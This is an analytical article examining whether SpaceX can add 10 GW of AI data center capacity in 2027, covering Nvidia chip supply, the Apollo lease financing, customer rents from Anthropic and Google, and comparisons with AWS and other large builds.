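The Decoder estimated in August that SpaceX's expansion could take more than two million Rubin GPUs. That estimate is lower mainly because the target was lower, at 10 GW. SpaceX had 1.4 GW in June, so it would need to add 8.6 GW, which at 3.0 to 3.6 kW per GPU takes 2.4 to 2.9 million GPUs. Exactly two million GPUs would mean 4.3 kW each, which is about right if the 8.6 GW also has to cover cooling and other overhead.

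Some counts of Rubin chips are also twice as high as others because each Rubin GPU is a package containing two large pieces of silicon, called dies, which are sometimes counted separately. Nvidia at first counted each die as a GPU and called the rack NVL144, then went back to counting packages and renamed it NVL72. Musk used the name NVL72 in August. If each die counts as a GPU, the same 10 GW would take 5.6 to 6.6 million GPUs.

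### What 200,000 chips a month adds up to

Musk gave the figure of about 200,000 GB300s a month in his prepared remarks on the October call. The published transcripts differ on a later answer about the same subject. Cape Fear Advisors found 220,000 a month in two of them and 20,000 in one, and ruled out the lower figure because it would add far too little power to match the company's forecast.

At 2.2 kW each, 200,000 GB300s need 0.44 GW. Adding that many each month for three months would add 1.3 GW to the 1.7 GW that SpaceX had at the end of September, for a total of 3.0 GW, the top of Musk's range for the end of the year. His chip count is therefore consistent with his power forecast, but the 0.3 GW that SpaceX added over the summer corresponds to only about 45,000 GB300s a month.

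If SpaceX installs the same number of GPUs each month in 2027 but uses Vera Rubins, it would add 0.60 to 0.72 GW a month, still below the 0.83 GW that Musk's target requires. To meet the target, it would have to install 230,000 to 280,000 Vera Rubin GPUs a month, 15% to 40% more than the current goal. The number of GPUs installed each month would have to grow by a smaller percentage than the power added, because each Vera Rubin draws more power than the current chips.

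That assumes SpaceX can switch to Vera Rubin on 1 January. If it kept installing GB300s through March, it would need 270,000 to 320,000 Vera Rubin GPUs in each of the remaining nine months.

### How much of Nvidia's output is that?

Cape Fear Advisors calculated in October that SpaceX's chip purchases for 2027 would equal 29% to 58% of Nvidia's annualized revenue. Nvidia's largest direct customer accounts for 16%, and direct customers are often manufacturers that assemble servers for several cloud companies. Those figures make Musk's plan look close to impossible.

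However, Nvidia is growing so fast that its latest quarterly revenue is a poor guide to 2027. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, up 103% in a year, with $107.6 billion of it from data centers. The company forecasts $130 billion for the current quarter and growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028 (roughly February 2027 to January 2028), according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If revenue was around $80 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, the whole year will come to about $420 billion, and fiscal 2028 to about $740 billion.

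The cost of the chips is harder to estimate. If Cape Fear Advisors compared its estimate with Nvidia's August results, the latest available at the time, its percentages imply $11 billion to $21 billion of chips per gigawatt. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the full cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion. If chips make up 60% of that, they cost $30 billion per gigawatt.

| Chip cost per GW | Cost of chips for 10 GW | Share of Nvidia's fiscal 2028 revenue | What a 16% share would buy |
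| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $11 billion | $110 billion | 15% | 10.8 GW |
| $21 billion | $210 billion | 28% | 5.6 GW |
| $30 billion | $300 billion | 41% | 3.9 GW |

At the lowest price, SpaceX would only need about as large a share of Nvidia's output as Nvidia's largest direct customer takes now. At the highest, it would need two-fifths of that output, while Nvidia also supplies nearly every other large AI developer. The middle row seems more realistic than the first, because the lowest price comes from SpaceX's own most favorable spending forecast.

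The real share is higher than the table suggests for two reasons. First, Nvidia's forecast is in dollars, and some of the growth may come from higher prices rather than more chips. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. Second, chips take time to get from Nvidia to a working data center, which Epoch AI assumes is between half a quarter and two quarters, with a middle estimate of one quarter. SpaceX's lag should be at the short end because it can count a GPU once it is installed, but most chips that Nvidia sells in the last weeks of 2027 will arrive too late.

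Nvidia also has to increase production of Vera Rubin very quickly. Shilov reports that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales. At the costs in the table, that is 0.7 to 1.8 GW of chips for all of Nvidia's customers. SpaceX alone would need an average of 2.5 GW per quarter in 2027. The $20 billion is a very strong start, and first-quarter sales are a poor guide to full production, but SpaceX can't get its chips evenly through the year unless Nvidia expands production almost immediately.

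### What has Nvidia promised?

The understanding with Nvidia that Musk mentioned in August was for "a very significant percentage of their GPUs next year", according to Sataua (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors*. Any share in the table would fit that description. An understanding may also be weaker than a contract, and Nvidia has only an interim chief executive, finance chief Colette Kress, according to its November results.

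Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a more specific June order for 5 to 10 GW, which would take 1.4 to 3.3 million Vera Rubin GPUs. Only the top of that range would meet Musk's current target. The timing is encouraging, since an order known to suppliers in June 2026 would have given Nvidia at least six months to reserve parts before the first 2027 deliveries. But the analysts don't say who placed the order, with whom, or whether it was firm.

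Udinmwen (2026) reported on 27 November, in *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing*, that SpaceX had secured $44 billion to buy Vera Rubin chips. That would pay for 1.5 to 4 GW of them. The financing is the best public evidence that SpaceX will get a large number of Rubin GPUs, but it covers well under half of what 10 GW requires.

SpaceX has also given up its alternatives to Nvidia. According to SpaceX's transcript of the August call, Musk said the company would build only on Nvidia hardware because Vera Rubin was the best architecture. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say SpaceX had seriously considered Google's TPUs and AMD's GPUs, and suspect it dropped them because Nvidia offered financial support. Exclusivity probably helps SpaceX get chips sooner. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design their own AI chips, so Nvidia has good reason to favor a huge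 customer that doesn't. SpaceX may become a rival too if TeraFab succeeds, but not in time to affect 2027. However, exclusivity also leaves SpaceX without another supplier if Nvidia runs late.

SpaceX is also adding a risk of its own with a new rack design. Musk wants to use a simplified version of the 72-GPU rack, designed for SpaceX's AI satellites, in data centers on the ground. He expects it to be cheaper and more effective. But a new design can have faults that engineers discover only after installing thousands of racks, and SpaceX would have little time to fix them in 2027.

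### Who else wants the same parts?

The Decoder lists some of the competing plans. OpenAI has announced at least 10 GW of Nvidia capacity, 6 GW from AMD and about 2 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic has announced up to 5 GW of additional Amazon capacity and about 3.5 GW of TPUs. These plans stretch over several years, but SpaceX wants to install as much Nvidia capacity in one year as OpenAI has announced in total.

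Microsoft's plans may clash with SpaceX's more directly. SemiAnalysis says Microsoft signed contracts for over 10 GW between January and early August 2026, mostly for capacity due in late 2027 and 2028. Nvidia would therefore have to supply chips for much of that capacity just as SpaceX was trying to finish its own expansion. SemiAnalysis also expects Microsoft to rent from SpaceX in the meantime. That would ease the conflict a little, because Microsoft would gain from chips going to SpaceX.

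Purchases of TPUs, Trainium and AMD chips relieve only some of the pressure on Nvidia's supply, because those chips depend on many of the same suppliers. TSMC makes the main dies for Nvidia and most of its rivals. It then mounts them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging, which requires specialized factories that take a long time to expand. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the memory. Each Rubin GPU uses eight stacks, so 3 million GPUs would need 24 million stacks. A shortage of memory or packaging would delay finished GPUs even if TSMC had spare dies.

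Nvidia is better placed than anyone to get these parts. Shilov puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, and the part owed to suppliers presumably reserves a lot of memory and packaging. A forecast of 75% growth also suggests Nvidia thinks it has secured most of what it needs for the year. If so, the shortage matters to SpaceX mainly because Nvidia can give it more chips only by giving other customers fewer.

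### Are chips or power the tighter limit?

Musk thinks power and cooling limit AI more than chips do. TechInsights (2026), a semiconductor analysis firm, similarly wrote in May that the industry had been wrong to think GPUs were its main constraint. This is plausible for the industry as a whole, because Nvidia doubled its revenue in a year, while American utilities can take years to connect a single large site.

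If Musk is right about the industry, SpaceX is better placed to get chips than its size suggests. Customers without electricity for their GPUs may agree to take them later, and Nvidia would rather sell to someone who can use them now. SpaceX's best way to get more chips would then be to have buildings ready before its competitors do. Its pace around Memphis suggests it could do this, but it would have to match that pace elsewhere.

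The industry-wide pattern may not apply to a company that wants such a large part of one supplier's output. If SpaceX builds its planned surplus of power and cooling, chips will become the limit. The 8 GW of power that SemiAnalysis has identified would run roughly 4 GW more compute than SpaceX expects to have at the end of 2026. Nvidia could supply the chips for that with 6% to 16% of its output. Power therefore looks like the tighter limit for the first few gigawatts in 2027, but chips could become an equally tight limit as SpaceX approaches 10 GW.

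### The 440,000-GPU cluster

The first large test of Nvidia's deliveries is a training cluster that SpaceX plans to finish by the end of June 2027. According to the transcript in 金融界, Musk said in October that it would be the world's most powerful, with 440,000 Vera Rubin units, and would be used to improve Grok. If a unit is one GPU package, the cluster would have 1.3 to 1.6 GW of nameplate compute, about as much as all of SpaceX's data centers had in the summer of 2026. If Musk was counting dies, it would have half as much.

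The $44 billion financing may be meant for this cluster. It works out to exactly $100,000 per GPU, close to what SemiAnalysis's cost estimate implies, but the match could easily be a coincidence.

SpaceX could install 440,000 GPUs in a little over two months at the pace Musk has set for the end of 2026, so the deadline leaves time for a slow start to Rubin production. Missing the deadline by more than a few weeks, whether because of chips, power or the new rack, would be a bad sign for the 10 GW. Meeting it would prove less, because the cluster needs only about 13% to 16% of the GPUs in Musk's plan for the year. If SpaceX had added only this cluster by the end of June, it would still have to install more than 8 GW in the following six months.

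## Who would pay for it?

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues assume a cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, so adding 10 GW in 2027 would cost about $500 billion, or an average of $125 billion a quarter. SpaceX's company-wide capital expenditure was $18.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $19.6 billion in the third, and it expects to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth. Even from the top of that range, quarterly spending would have to more than triple and stay at that level for a year.

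SpaceX's profits would cover only a small part of the cost. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to help with the upfront spending, and customers to pay rents high enough for SpaceX to recover its money in less than a year.

### Does a gigawatt cost $50 billion?

SpaceX's own spending gives a rough check on the cost per gigawatt. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI business accounted for $15.8 billion of capital expenditure in the second quarter. SpaceX installed 0.4 GW in that quarter, so it spent about $40 billion per gigawatt. If AI took the same share of spending in the third quarter, when SpaceX installed 0.3 GW, the figure for that quarter is about $56 billion. The average for the two quarters is about $47 billion, which is probably a little high as a measure of cost because SpaceX pays for power equipment and buildings before it installs the chips.

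Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, has a higher estimate. He thinks SpaceX's first 2 GW of Vera Rubin systems could bring Nvidia about $100 billion, according to the news site Forkast. That would be $50 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's equipment alone, before buildings and power. SemiAnalysis's figure is therefore reasonable, but the total for 10 GW could easily be off by $100 billion or more in either direction. Even if a gigawatt cost only $30 billion, SpaceX would need $75 billion a quarter, about twice what it expects to spend at the end of 2026.

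SpaceX's spending forecasts have been rising quickly. In August, Johnsen told investors to expect spending in each of the next two quarters to be similar to the second quarter's, according to Fortune. That was right for the third quarter, but the guidance for the fourth is about double that level. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* uses the upper figure for the financing in its headline.

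### What SpaceX earns

SpaceX made its first profit as a public company in the third quarter. It had revenue of $14.6 billion, operating income of $2.8 billion and adjusted EBITDA of $8.8 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*). EBITDA is profit before interest, tax and the yearly write-down of equipment, and is the closest of these figures to the cash a company can invest. At that rate, SpaceX's adjusted EBITDA would be about $35 billion a year, or 7% of $500 billion, and it would need some of that for rockets, satellites and interest.

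Capital expenditure was already more than twice EBITDA in the third quarter. Money from the June share offering presumably covered some of the difference. *SpaceX kicks off its debut investment-grade bond sale* (Dina, 2026) reported that SpaceX also went to the bond market for the first time that month, seeking at least $20 billion for its data centers. An investment-grade rating means rating agencies consider default unlikely, so the company can usually borrow cheaply.

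*SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips* (Hoffman, 2026) places SpaceX between mature companies like Google and Meta and startups like OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX has a better credit rating than the startups would get, but it is far less profitable than Google.

### The Apollo lease

The main financing announced since October is a lease arranged by the investment firm Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs. Press reports give at least three different figures for its size, and adding them would count the same deal more than once.

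| Figure | Date | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About $40 billion | 26 October | The loan principal in the original commitment |
| About $44 billion | 20 November | The notes that Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced for investors |
| Up to $51.3 billion | 4 December | All the equipment, including the 15% that SpaceX pays for upfront |

An Apollo affiliate will buy the chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, as Reuters' *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026) reported after the first filing. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs*, in Second Order by TKN (2026), gives the signed terms. SpaceX pays 15% of the price of each batch before the lessor buys it, or about $7.7 billion if the lessor buys everything. It then pays off the other 85%, about $43.6 billion, over 19 quarters at about 8.28% interest. With every batch running, the payments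 are nearly $3.2 billion a quarter in the first year. SpaceX can buy the machines for a nominal sum at the end, so the lease is in effect a purchase in installments.

The rate is high for a company with SpaceX's rating. The largest block of notes, about $25.2 billion, yields 8.259%, while American investment-grade bonds averaged about 5.95% that day, according to *华尔街官宣迄今最大GPU租赁融资* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. On $43.6 billion, the difference is about $1 billion a year in interest. In October, DiMauro and Hoffman had already described the rates as sharply higher than those on SpaceX's previous bonds, which they took as a sign of growing worry about AI (*SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread*, 2026).

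Some of the extra cost is specific to SpaceX. Davis Hebert of the research firm CreditSights told reporters that SpaceX's earlier bonds had fallen sharply after they began trading, which left some investors suspicious of the new deal. Lenders also struggle to predict what a used GPU will be worth in four years. According to 财联社, some tried to stop SpaceX from launching their collateral into space, where it would be hard to repossess.

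Still, investors ordered more of the notes than were on offer, and Apollo and Goldman Sachs enlarged the deal. BlackRock was among the anchor investors (Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026) lists the others). So SpaceX can raise tens of billions of dollars for chips in a nervous market, but it has to pay a premium, and this deal covers at most a tenth of the $500 billion.

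### The other $420 billion

The lease financing and a year of EBITDA at the third-quarter rate come to about $79 billion. That leaves about $420 billion uncovered, which is nearly ten more loans the size of Apollo's.

The obvious next step is to lease more chips. If SpaceX leased all the chips for 10 GW on the December terms, and they cost $30 billion per gigawatt, it would pay $45 billion upfront. Once all the machines had arrived, it would pay nearly $19 billion a quarter, more than the whole company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It would also need about $200 billion for buildings, power and cooling, which lenders may want to finance separately.

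SpaceX would have to compete with many other companies for the money. Scott Goodwin, a co-founder of the hedge fund manager Diameter Capital Partners, said in November that companies will need about $1.5 trillion to buy AI chips. SpaceX's $300 billion would be a fifth of that. The bank Barclays has warned that investors are running out of room for unsecured bonds from the biggest AI spenders, and it expects a growing share of the borrowing to shift to shorter-term debt tied to chips and data centers. That could help SpaceX, which has already arranged one such deal, but other borrowers will be seeking the same kind of debt.

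The first of SemiAnalysis's two answers is vendor financing, in which Nvidia might let SpaceX pay later, lend it money or guarantee its debts. SemiAnalysis doesn't say how much help it expects. If Nvidia deferred payment on half of a $300 billion chip order, it would be owed $150 billion, about a fifth of its likely revenue for fiscal 2028. Nvidia could perhaps afford that for one customer, but its shareholders might object.

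Customers could also pay in advance, but a customer who can leave after 90 days has little reason to pay several years of rent upfront. Three months of payments from Anthropic and Google would bring in only $6.5 billion.

The free part of the SemiAnalysis article doesn't cover a sale of new shares, which could raise more than most of these options. At the $1.8 trillion valuation of the June offering, $100 billion of new shares would dilute existing owners by only about 5%. The difficulty is the price SpaceX would get, since by early August its shares had fallen to about half their June peak of $211. Musk has also called a merger with Tesla a "good idea", and the two boards have set up a committee to study it. A merger might make borrowing easier, but it would probably take up much of 2027.

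### How SemiAnalysis gets to $300 billion

The second source of money would be rent, which SemiAnalysis expects to be $30 million to $50 million per megawatt a year, or $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. SemiAnalysis writes that this rent "pays back the capex in less than a year".

Their own numbers don't support that. A gigawatt that costs $50 billion and earns $50 billion a year takes a year to pay for itself, before the cost of gas and staff. At $30 billion a year, it takes 20 months, which would still be very good for a data center. The payback could be quicker if the analysts were counting only SpaceX's own cash and leaving out money from Nvidia or a lender, but SpaceX would still owe that money.

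The analysts use these rents to calculate annualized revenue (ARR) of $300 billion by the end of 2027. They assume that SpaceX rents out half of the capacity it adds during the year and uses the other half to train Grok and the models behind Cursor. The table shows what the rented half would earn at different prices if SpaceX adds 10 GW, as Musk currently plans, or 6 GW, the low end of the range SemiAnalysis attributed to him in August. The lowest price is SemiAnalysis's estimate of what an ordinary neocloud charges.

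| Yearly rent per GW | SpaceX adds 10 GW, rents out 5 | SpaceX adds 6 GW, rents out 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 billion | $250 billion | $150 billion |
| $30 billion | $150 billion | $90 billion |
| $12 billion | $60 billion | $36 billion |

Even the best case falls $50 billion short of $300 billion, so the forecast must include revenue from older machines or from the rest of the company, which is plausible. In August, S&P Global (2026) noted SpaceX's target of $100 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, although the company's third-quarter revenue was only $58 billion annualized. But the forecast also depends on SpaceX getting the top price and building nearly the full 10 GW. If it gets the bottom price or builds only 6 GW, the new machines will earn half as much as in the best case, or a little more.

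An apparently earlier version of the headline by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the ARR at $500 billion. SpaceX would earn exactly that by renting out all 10 GW at the top price, so the analysts may have reduced the figure after deciding that Grok would need half the capacity.

ARR is also of little use for working out how SpaceX would pay for the construction, because it is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If SpaceX added capacity evenly through 2027, the 5 GW for customers would run for half the year on average. At the top price, it would bring in $125 billion during 2027, a quarter of what SpaceX would have to spend, and most of the bills would be due before customers paid.

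### Why an AI company might pay so much

SemiAnalysis thinks an AI company can sell more than $100 billion of output a year from a single gigawatt. If that is right, a company paying $50 billion of that in rent would have more than $50 billion left to cover everything else.

The estimate is for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Developers usually charge business customers by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. SemiAnalysis recorded the requests that AI agents make while writing software, then simulated a leading model handling them on GB300 systems to estimate how many tokens each GPU processes per second. It multiplied those tokens by their prices, using separate prices for text the model reads, text it has stored from earlier requests and text it writes.

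A gigawatt powers about 455,000 GB300s, so $100 billion a year per gigawatt is $25 per GPU-hour. The analysts estimate that ordinary rent is about $3 per GPU-hour, so a developer paying that would keep 88% of its sales after paying for the machines. This is in line with the margin of over 85% that SemiAnalysis calculated for one of Anthropic's models in June. The analysts also cite a leaked investor call in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek said it earns back the cost of its GPUs in ten months. These figures make it quite believable that selling tokens is very profitable when the machines are busy.

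However, developers use a lot of their computing for training, experiments and free users, and paid demand falls at night and on weekends. If half of a rented gigawatt serves paying customers, and that half runs at 60% of its capacity on average, sales drop from $100 billion to $30 billion, only just enough to pay SpaceX's lowest rent. A developer could avoid some of this loss by training its models on cheaper machines elsewhere and using SpaceX's only for paid work.

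Token prices may also fall. The estimate uses the API prices that developers charge, but large customers can often negotiate discounts, and rival developers with margins of 85% can undercut each other substantially. If token prices halved, a developer paying $50 billion for a gigawatt would have nothing left, even with every GPU fully busy. Better software could offset some of the fall by producing more tokens per machine.

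Demand would also have to grow enormously. If customers rented 5 GW from SpaceX and earned $100 billion a year on each gigawatt, buyers would have to spend an extra $500 billion a year on AI output from SpaceX's machines alone. Many other companies are also adding capacity and hoping to sell to the same buyers.

### What customers pay now

SpaceX's two best-known contracts show that at least some customers will pay far more than the usual rate. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs. This is more than the 230,000 in Colossus 1, so the contract presumably covers some of Colossus 2 as well. Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000. A month has about 730 hours, which gives the hourly price of each GPU:

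$1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 ÷ 730 ≈ $5.27

$920 million ÷ 110,000 ÷ 730 ≈ $11.46

| | Per GPU-hour | Per GW a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $5.27 | About $30 billion |
| Google | $11.46 | About $46 billion |
| SemiAnalysis's market rate | $3.00 | About $12 billion |

The last column assumes that Google's GPUs and those Anthropic rents outside Colossus 1 each draw 2.2 kW, like a GB300. On that basis, the two contracts fall almost exactly at the ends of SemiAnalysis's range of $30 billion to $50 billion, which is probably where the range comes from. Anthropic's price per GPU looks low because most of the chips in Colossus 1 are older models.

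Some of the premium pays for flexibility. *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) says that Google's contract runs for three years but that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, which makes it "effectively a 3-month deal with automatic renewal". Customers normally pay more for a short commitment than a long one, but Google pays more than even the usual short-term rate. The analysts say they had never seen a deal so large and so short.

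Two other reports may describe the same agreement. Forkast mentions $6.7 billion of cloud contracts, booked in the summer, with service starting in October 2026. Data Center Dynamics has reported a contract worth $13.3 billion a year, and $6.7 billion is almost exactly six months of that.

Anthropic's contract is worth $15 billion a year and Google's $11 billion. With the $13.3 billion contract, the total is about $39 billion a year, which is large for a business that barely existed at the start of 2026 but only 13% of $300 billion. In *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, Gerut (2026) reports that the computing leases helped push AI revenue past Starlink's in the third quarter.

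The business also began with very few customers. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reported that a single buyer, apparently Anthropic, supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter. That is about $1.5 billion, or nearly all of the $1.6 billion SpaceX earned from cloud agreements that quarter.

### Microsoft

Half of the forecast $300 billion in ARR depends on a customer that SpaceX doesn't appear to have signed. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues predicted in August that Microsoft would rent the most, and called a deal for 3 GW at $50 billion per gigawatt a year "realistic". That deal would bring in $150 billion a year and use three of the 5 GW that SpaceX would have available to rent. Coverage of SpaceX's results in October named Anthropic and Google as cloud customers. SpaceX and Microsoft are both public companies, so they would find it very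 hard to keep quiet about a contract ten times the size of Anthropic's, though a much smaller one might attract less attention.

The analysts' case for the deal starts with Microsoft's right to sell OpenAI's models without paying to train them. Since April 2026, Microsoft also no longer has to share 20% of the revenue. But it has promised OpenAI so much computing capacity, at about $14 billion per gigawatt a year, that it has little left for its own sales. If Microsoft could earn $100 billion from a gigawatt, it would make money even at SpaceX's prices.

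Those prices look less attractive next to Microsoft's other contracts. The 10 GW it had signed for by August will cost about $300 billion over the full length of the contracts, or $30 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX would charge more than that per gigawatt for one year. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some of the contracts cover only buildings or electricity. Microsoft might also pay a lot for compute it can use until that capacity arrives. But its shortage would start to ease in late 2027, just as SpaceX was finishing its 10 GW, and Microsoft could leave with 90 days' notice.

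### Ninety days against five years

The main objection to the plan is that customers commit for three months at a time, while SpaceX commits for years. The rating agency KBRA says the Apollo lease contains a "hell-or-high-water" clause, under which SpaceX must pay the rent whatever happens. The payments start after the chips arrive, even if a building has no power yet or a customer has just left.

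TechInsights' *SpaceX's Quiet AI Empire Revealed in Galactic S-1* (2026) puts the Anthropic lease at $45 billion, which is three years of payments. Google's would come to $33 billion on the same basis. But the cloud agreements that SpaceX signed in the second quarter carried only $14.1 billion in contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE. That figure presumably leaves out most of the revenue that customers could still cancel, which the headline values include.

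Investors had reason to worry about this in the autumn. AI shares fell sharply in November, and technology stocks were falling again on the day Apollo announced that it had priced the notes. A fall in share prices doesn't cancel contracts, but AI developers that depend on investors may have to cut back when raising money becomes more expensive, and a 90-day rental is one of the easiest things to cut.

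SemiAnalysis treats the short terms as an advantage. Because Microsoft could leave so easily, the analysts see "zero balance sheet risk" for it and think its finance chief, Amy Hood, could approve the deal without much trouble. This explains well why customers sign, but it gives them no reason to stay, and SpaceX takes on the risk that Microsoft avoids.

The analysts expect customers to stay because they have few alternatives. Most neoclouds can't offer large clusters on short terms because their lenders insist on customers who commit for several years. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the money to do so, but they have more valuable long-term uses for their machines. SpaceX can also deliver in three to five months, faster than anyone else. *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Musk expects many neoclouds to fail or merge. That would leave customers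 with even fewer alternatives. *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that he attributed SpaceX's own ability to borrow to its mix of businesses and its credit rating.

Scarcity probably explains the prices that Anthropic and Google agreed to in 2026. It is a weaker reason to expect similar prices at the end of 2027, because the forecast requires SpaceX to add an enormous amount of computing capacity without bringing down the price. In July, SemiAnalysis also predicted that Meta would soon offer contracts like SpaceX's, since renting out just 200 MW could earn it $10 billion a year. High prices give every company with spare machines a reason to do the same.

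SpaceX could probably afford the payments on the Apollo lease even if rents fell to the market rate of $12 billion per gigawatt a year. At $30 billion of chips per gigawatt, $51.3 billion buys about 1.7 GW, which would earn roughly $20 billion a year if fully rented. The lease would cost just under $13 billion in its first full year, so SpaceX would have to keep a little over 60% of the machines rented to cover it, and more to pay for power and staff.

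Paying for the full 10 GW would be much harder at those prices. A gigawatt that cost $50 billion would take more than four years to pay for itself, even if SpaceX rented out every GPU and had no running costs. It would take more than eight years if half the machines were training Grok. Lenders can make the same calculation, so a fall in rents early in 2027 could stop the expansion well before any customer cancelled.

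## Has anyone built this fast, and how good are the forecasters' records?

No company appears to have come close to adding 10 GW of computing capacity in a year. The largest reported addition is Amazon's 3.9 GW in 2025, and SpaceX added about 1.1 GW in the year to September 2026. Musk has announced capacity months before it existed, although the gigawatt he claimed in January was in place by the summer. SemiAnalysis has been good at spotting his projects early, but it has much less of a public record of forecasting, more than a year ahead, how much capacity a company will finish.

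### Is 13 GW as much as Google has built?

Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that 13 GW roughly equals all the data center capacity Google built from 1999 to 2026. Google doesn't publish its capacity in gigawatts, but its electricity use allows a rough check. Galileo Research (2026) gives 30.8 terawatt-hours (TWh) for 2024, and Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's electricity demand rose 37% in 2025. Its 2025 use was therefore about 42.2 TWh, or 42,200 GWh.

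42,200 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 4.8 GW

This is Google's average draw in 2025. If demand grows by another 37% in 2026, the average for the year will be about 6.6 GW, and the draw in December will be about 7.7 GW. If Google has 13 GW of capacity by then, it will be using a little under 60% of it. That is believable, because people search and watch videos less at night, and new buildings take time to fill. But the same electricity figures would fit 10 GW or 15 GW of capacity, so the check shows only that SemiAnalysis's number is about the right size.

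The two companies' gigawatt figures also measure different things. SemiAnalysis tracks the power that buildings can supply to computers (IT power), while Musk counts installed GPUs. Filling 13 GW of buildings with chips is harder than putting up the buildings, so in that respect the comparison understates how hard Musk's target is. Much of Google's capacity also runs services such as search and YouTube and was not built for AI.

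Google will also keep building after 2026. If it had 13 GW at the end of that year and grew by 37% again, it would have nearly 18 GW at the end of 2027, well ahead of SpaceX. SemiAnalysis described SpaceX's planned capacity as "roughly equivalent" to Google's lifetime capacity, but Tom's Hardware overstated this as "more" in the headline of *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*.

### The most anyone has added in a year

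Amazon said that its cloud business, AWS, added 3.9 GW of power capacity in 2025. That autumn, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AWS had added more than 3.8 GW in the previous twelve months and that this was more than any other cloud provider had added. He told analysts that this capacity "consists of power, datacentre and chips", Computer Weekly reported, so it should be fairly close to what SpaceX counts. If Amazon's figure also includes cooling, the computers alone would account for perhaps 3.3 GW.

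| Builder | Capacity added | Period | What the figure counts | Rate per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX's plan | 10 GW | 2027 | Nameplate compute | 10 GW |
| AWS | 3.9 GW | 2025 | Power capacity, with buildings and chips | 3.9 GW |
| SpaceX, all sites | 1.1 GW | Year to September 2026 | Nameplate compute | 1.1 GW |
| Colossus 2 | 0.95 GW | February 2025 to June 2026 | IT power | 0.7 GW |
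| Stargate Abilene | 0.82 GW | About two years | IT power | 0.4 GW |

SpaceX would have to build 2.5 to 3 times as much capacity in 2027 as AWS did in 2025. AWS has been building data centers for many years and already has sites, suppliers and construction teams in many places. SemiAnalysis may be right that SpaceX puts up a single building faster than anyone else, but AWS still adds far more capacity in a year because it builds at so many sites at once.

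Amazon's plans are also relevant to the claim that SpaceX will be the world's biggest AI cloud. Jassy said in autumn 2025 that AWS had doubled its capacity since 2022. It had added 3.8 GW in the previous year alone, so its total must have been at least 7.6 GW. He expects that to double again by the end of 2027, to at least 15 GW. Much of AWS's capacity runs ordinary websites and databases, so SpaceX could still have more for AI.

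It is also unclear how much of SpaceX's capacity would count as cloud capacity. SemiAnalysis assumes that Grok and Cursor will take half of what SpaceX adds in 2027. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* reports that SpaceX will reserve most of its future capacity for outside customers.

### Abilene and Hyperion

In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that xAI had built in six months at Colossus 2 what took OpenAI and its partners Oracle and Crusoe 15 months in Abilene, Texas, the best-known site in OpenAI's Stargate data center program. That would make xAI two and a half times as fast. But xAI started with an existing warehouse, and its chips didn't start running until about two months later.

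Colossus 2's lead is smaller over a longer period. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives Abilene 824 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the site's construction at around two years. Colossus 2 reached 946 MW of IT power fifteen and a half months after workers began clearing land. It therefore grew not quite twice as fast as Abilene, which is still remarkable for a company that had built only one data center before.

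Knuhtsen and colleagues say that Colossus 2 is adding nearly two Abilenes, or 2 GW, in just under a year. Epoch AI's log and projection for the site show less growth, 1.3 GW between January 2026 and February 2027. SemiAnalysis is presumably also counting newer buildings such as Gun Range, which Epoch AI may not have added yet.

Epoch AI expects Hyperion, the campus Meta is building in Louisiana, to have 1,632 MW of IT power when finished. The ranking gives 2028 as the completion date, while Cottier, in *Largest AI Data Center*, also from Epoch AI, expects completion in late 2027 or early 2028. Musk's plan for 2027 would require building the equivalent of six Hyperions in a single year, though Hyperion is only part of what Meta can build in that time, since it is also building elsewhere.

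The five largest planned data centers in the ranking include Hyperion, Colossus 2, and sites for Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. At full size they would total 9.1 GW, and four are due to be completed in 2028. SpaceX would have to add more than that combined capacity in one year.

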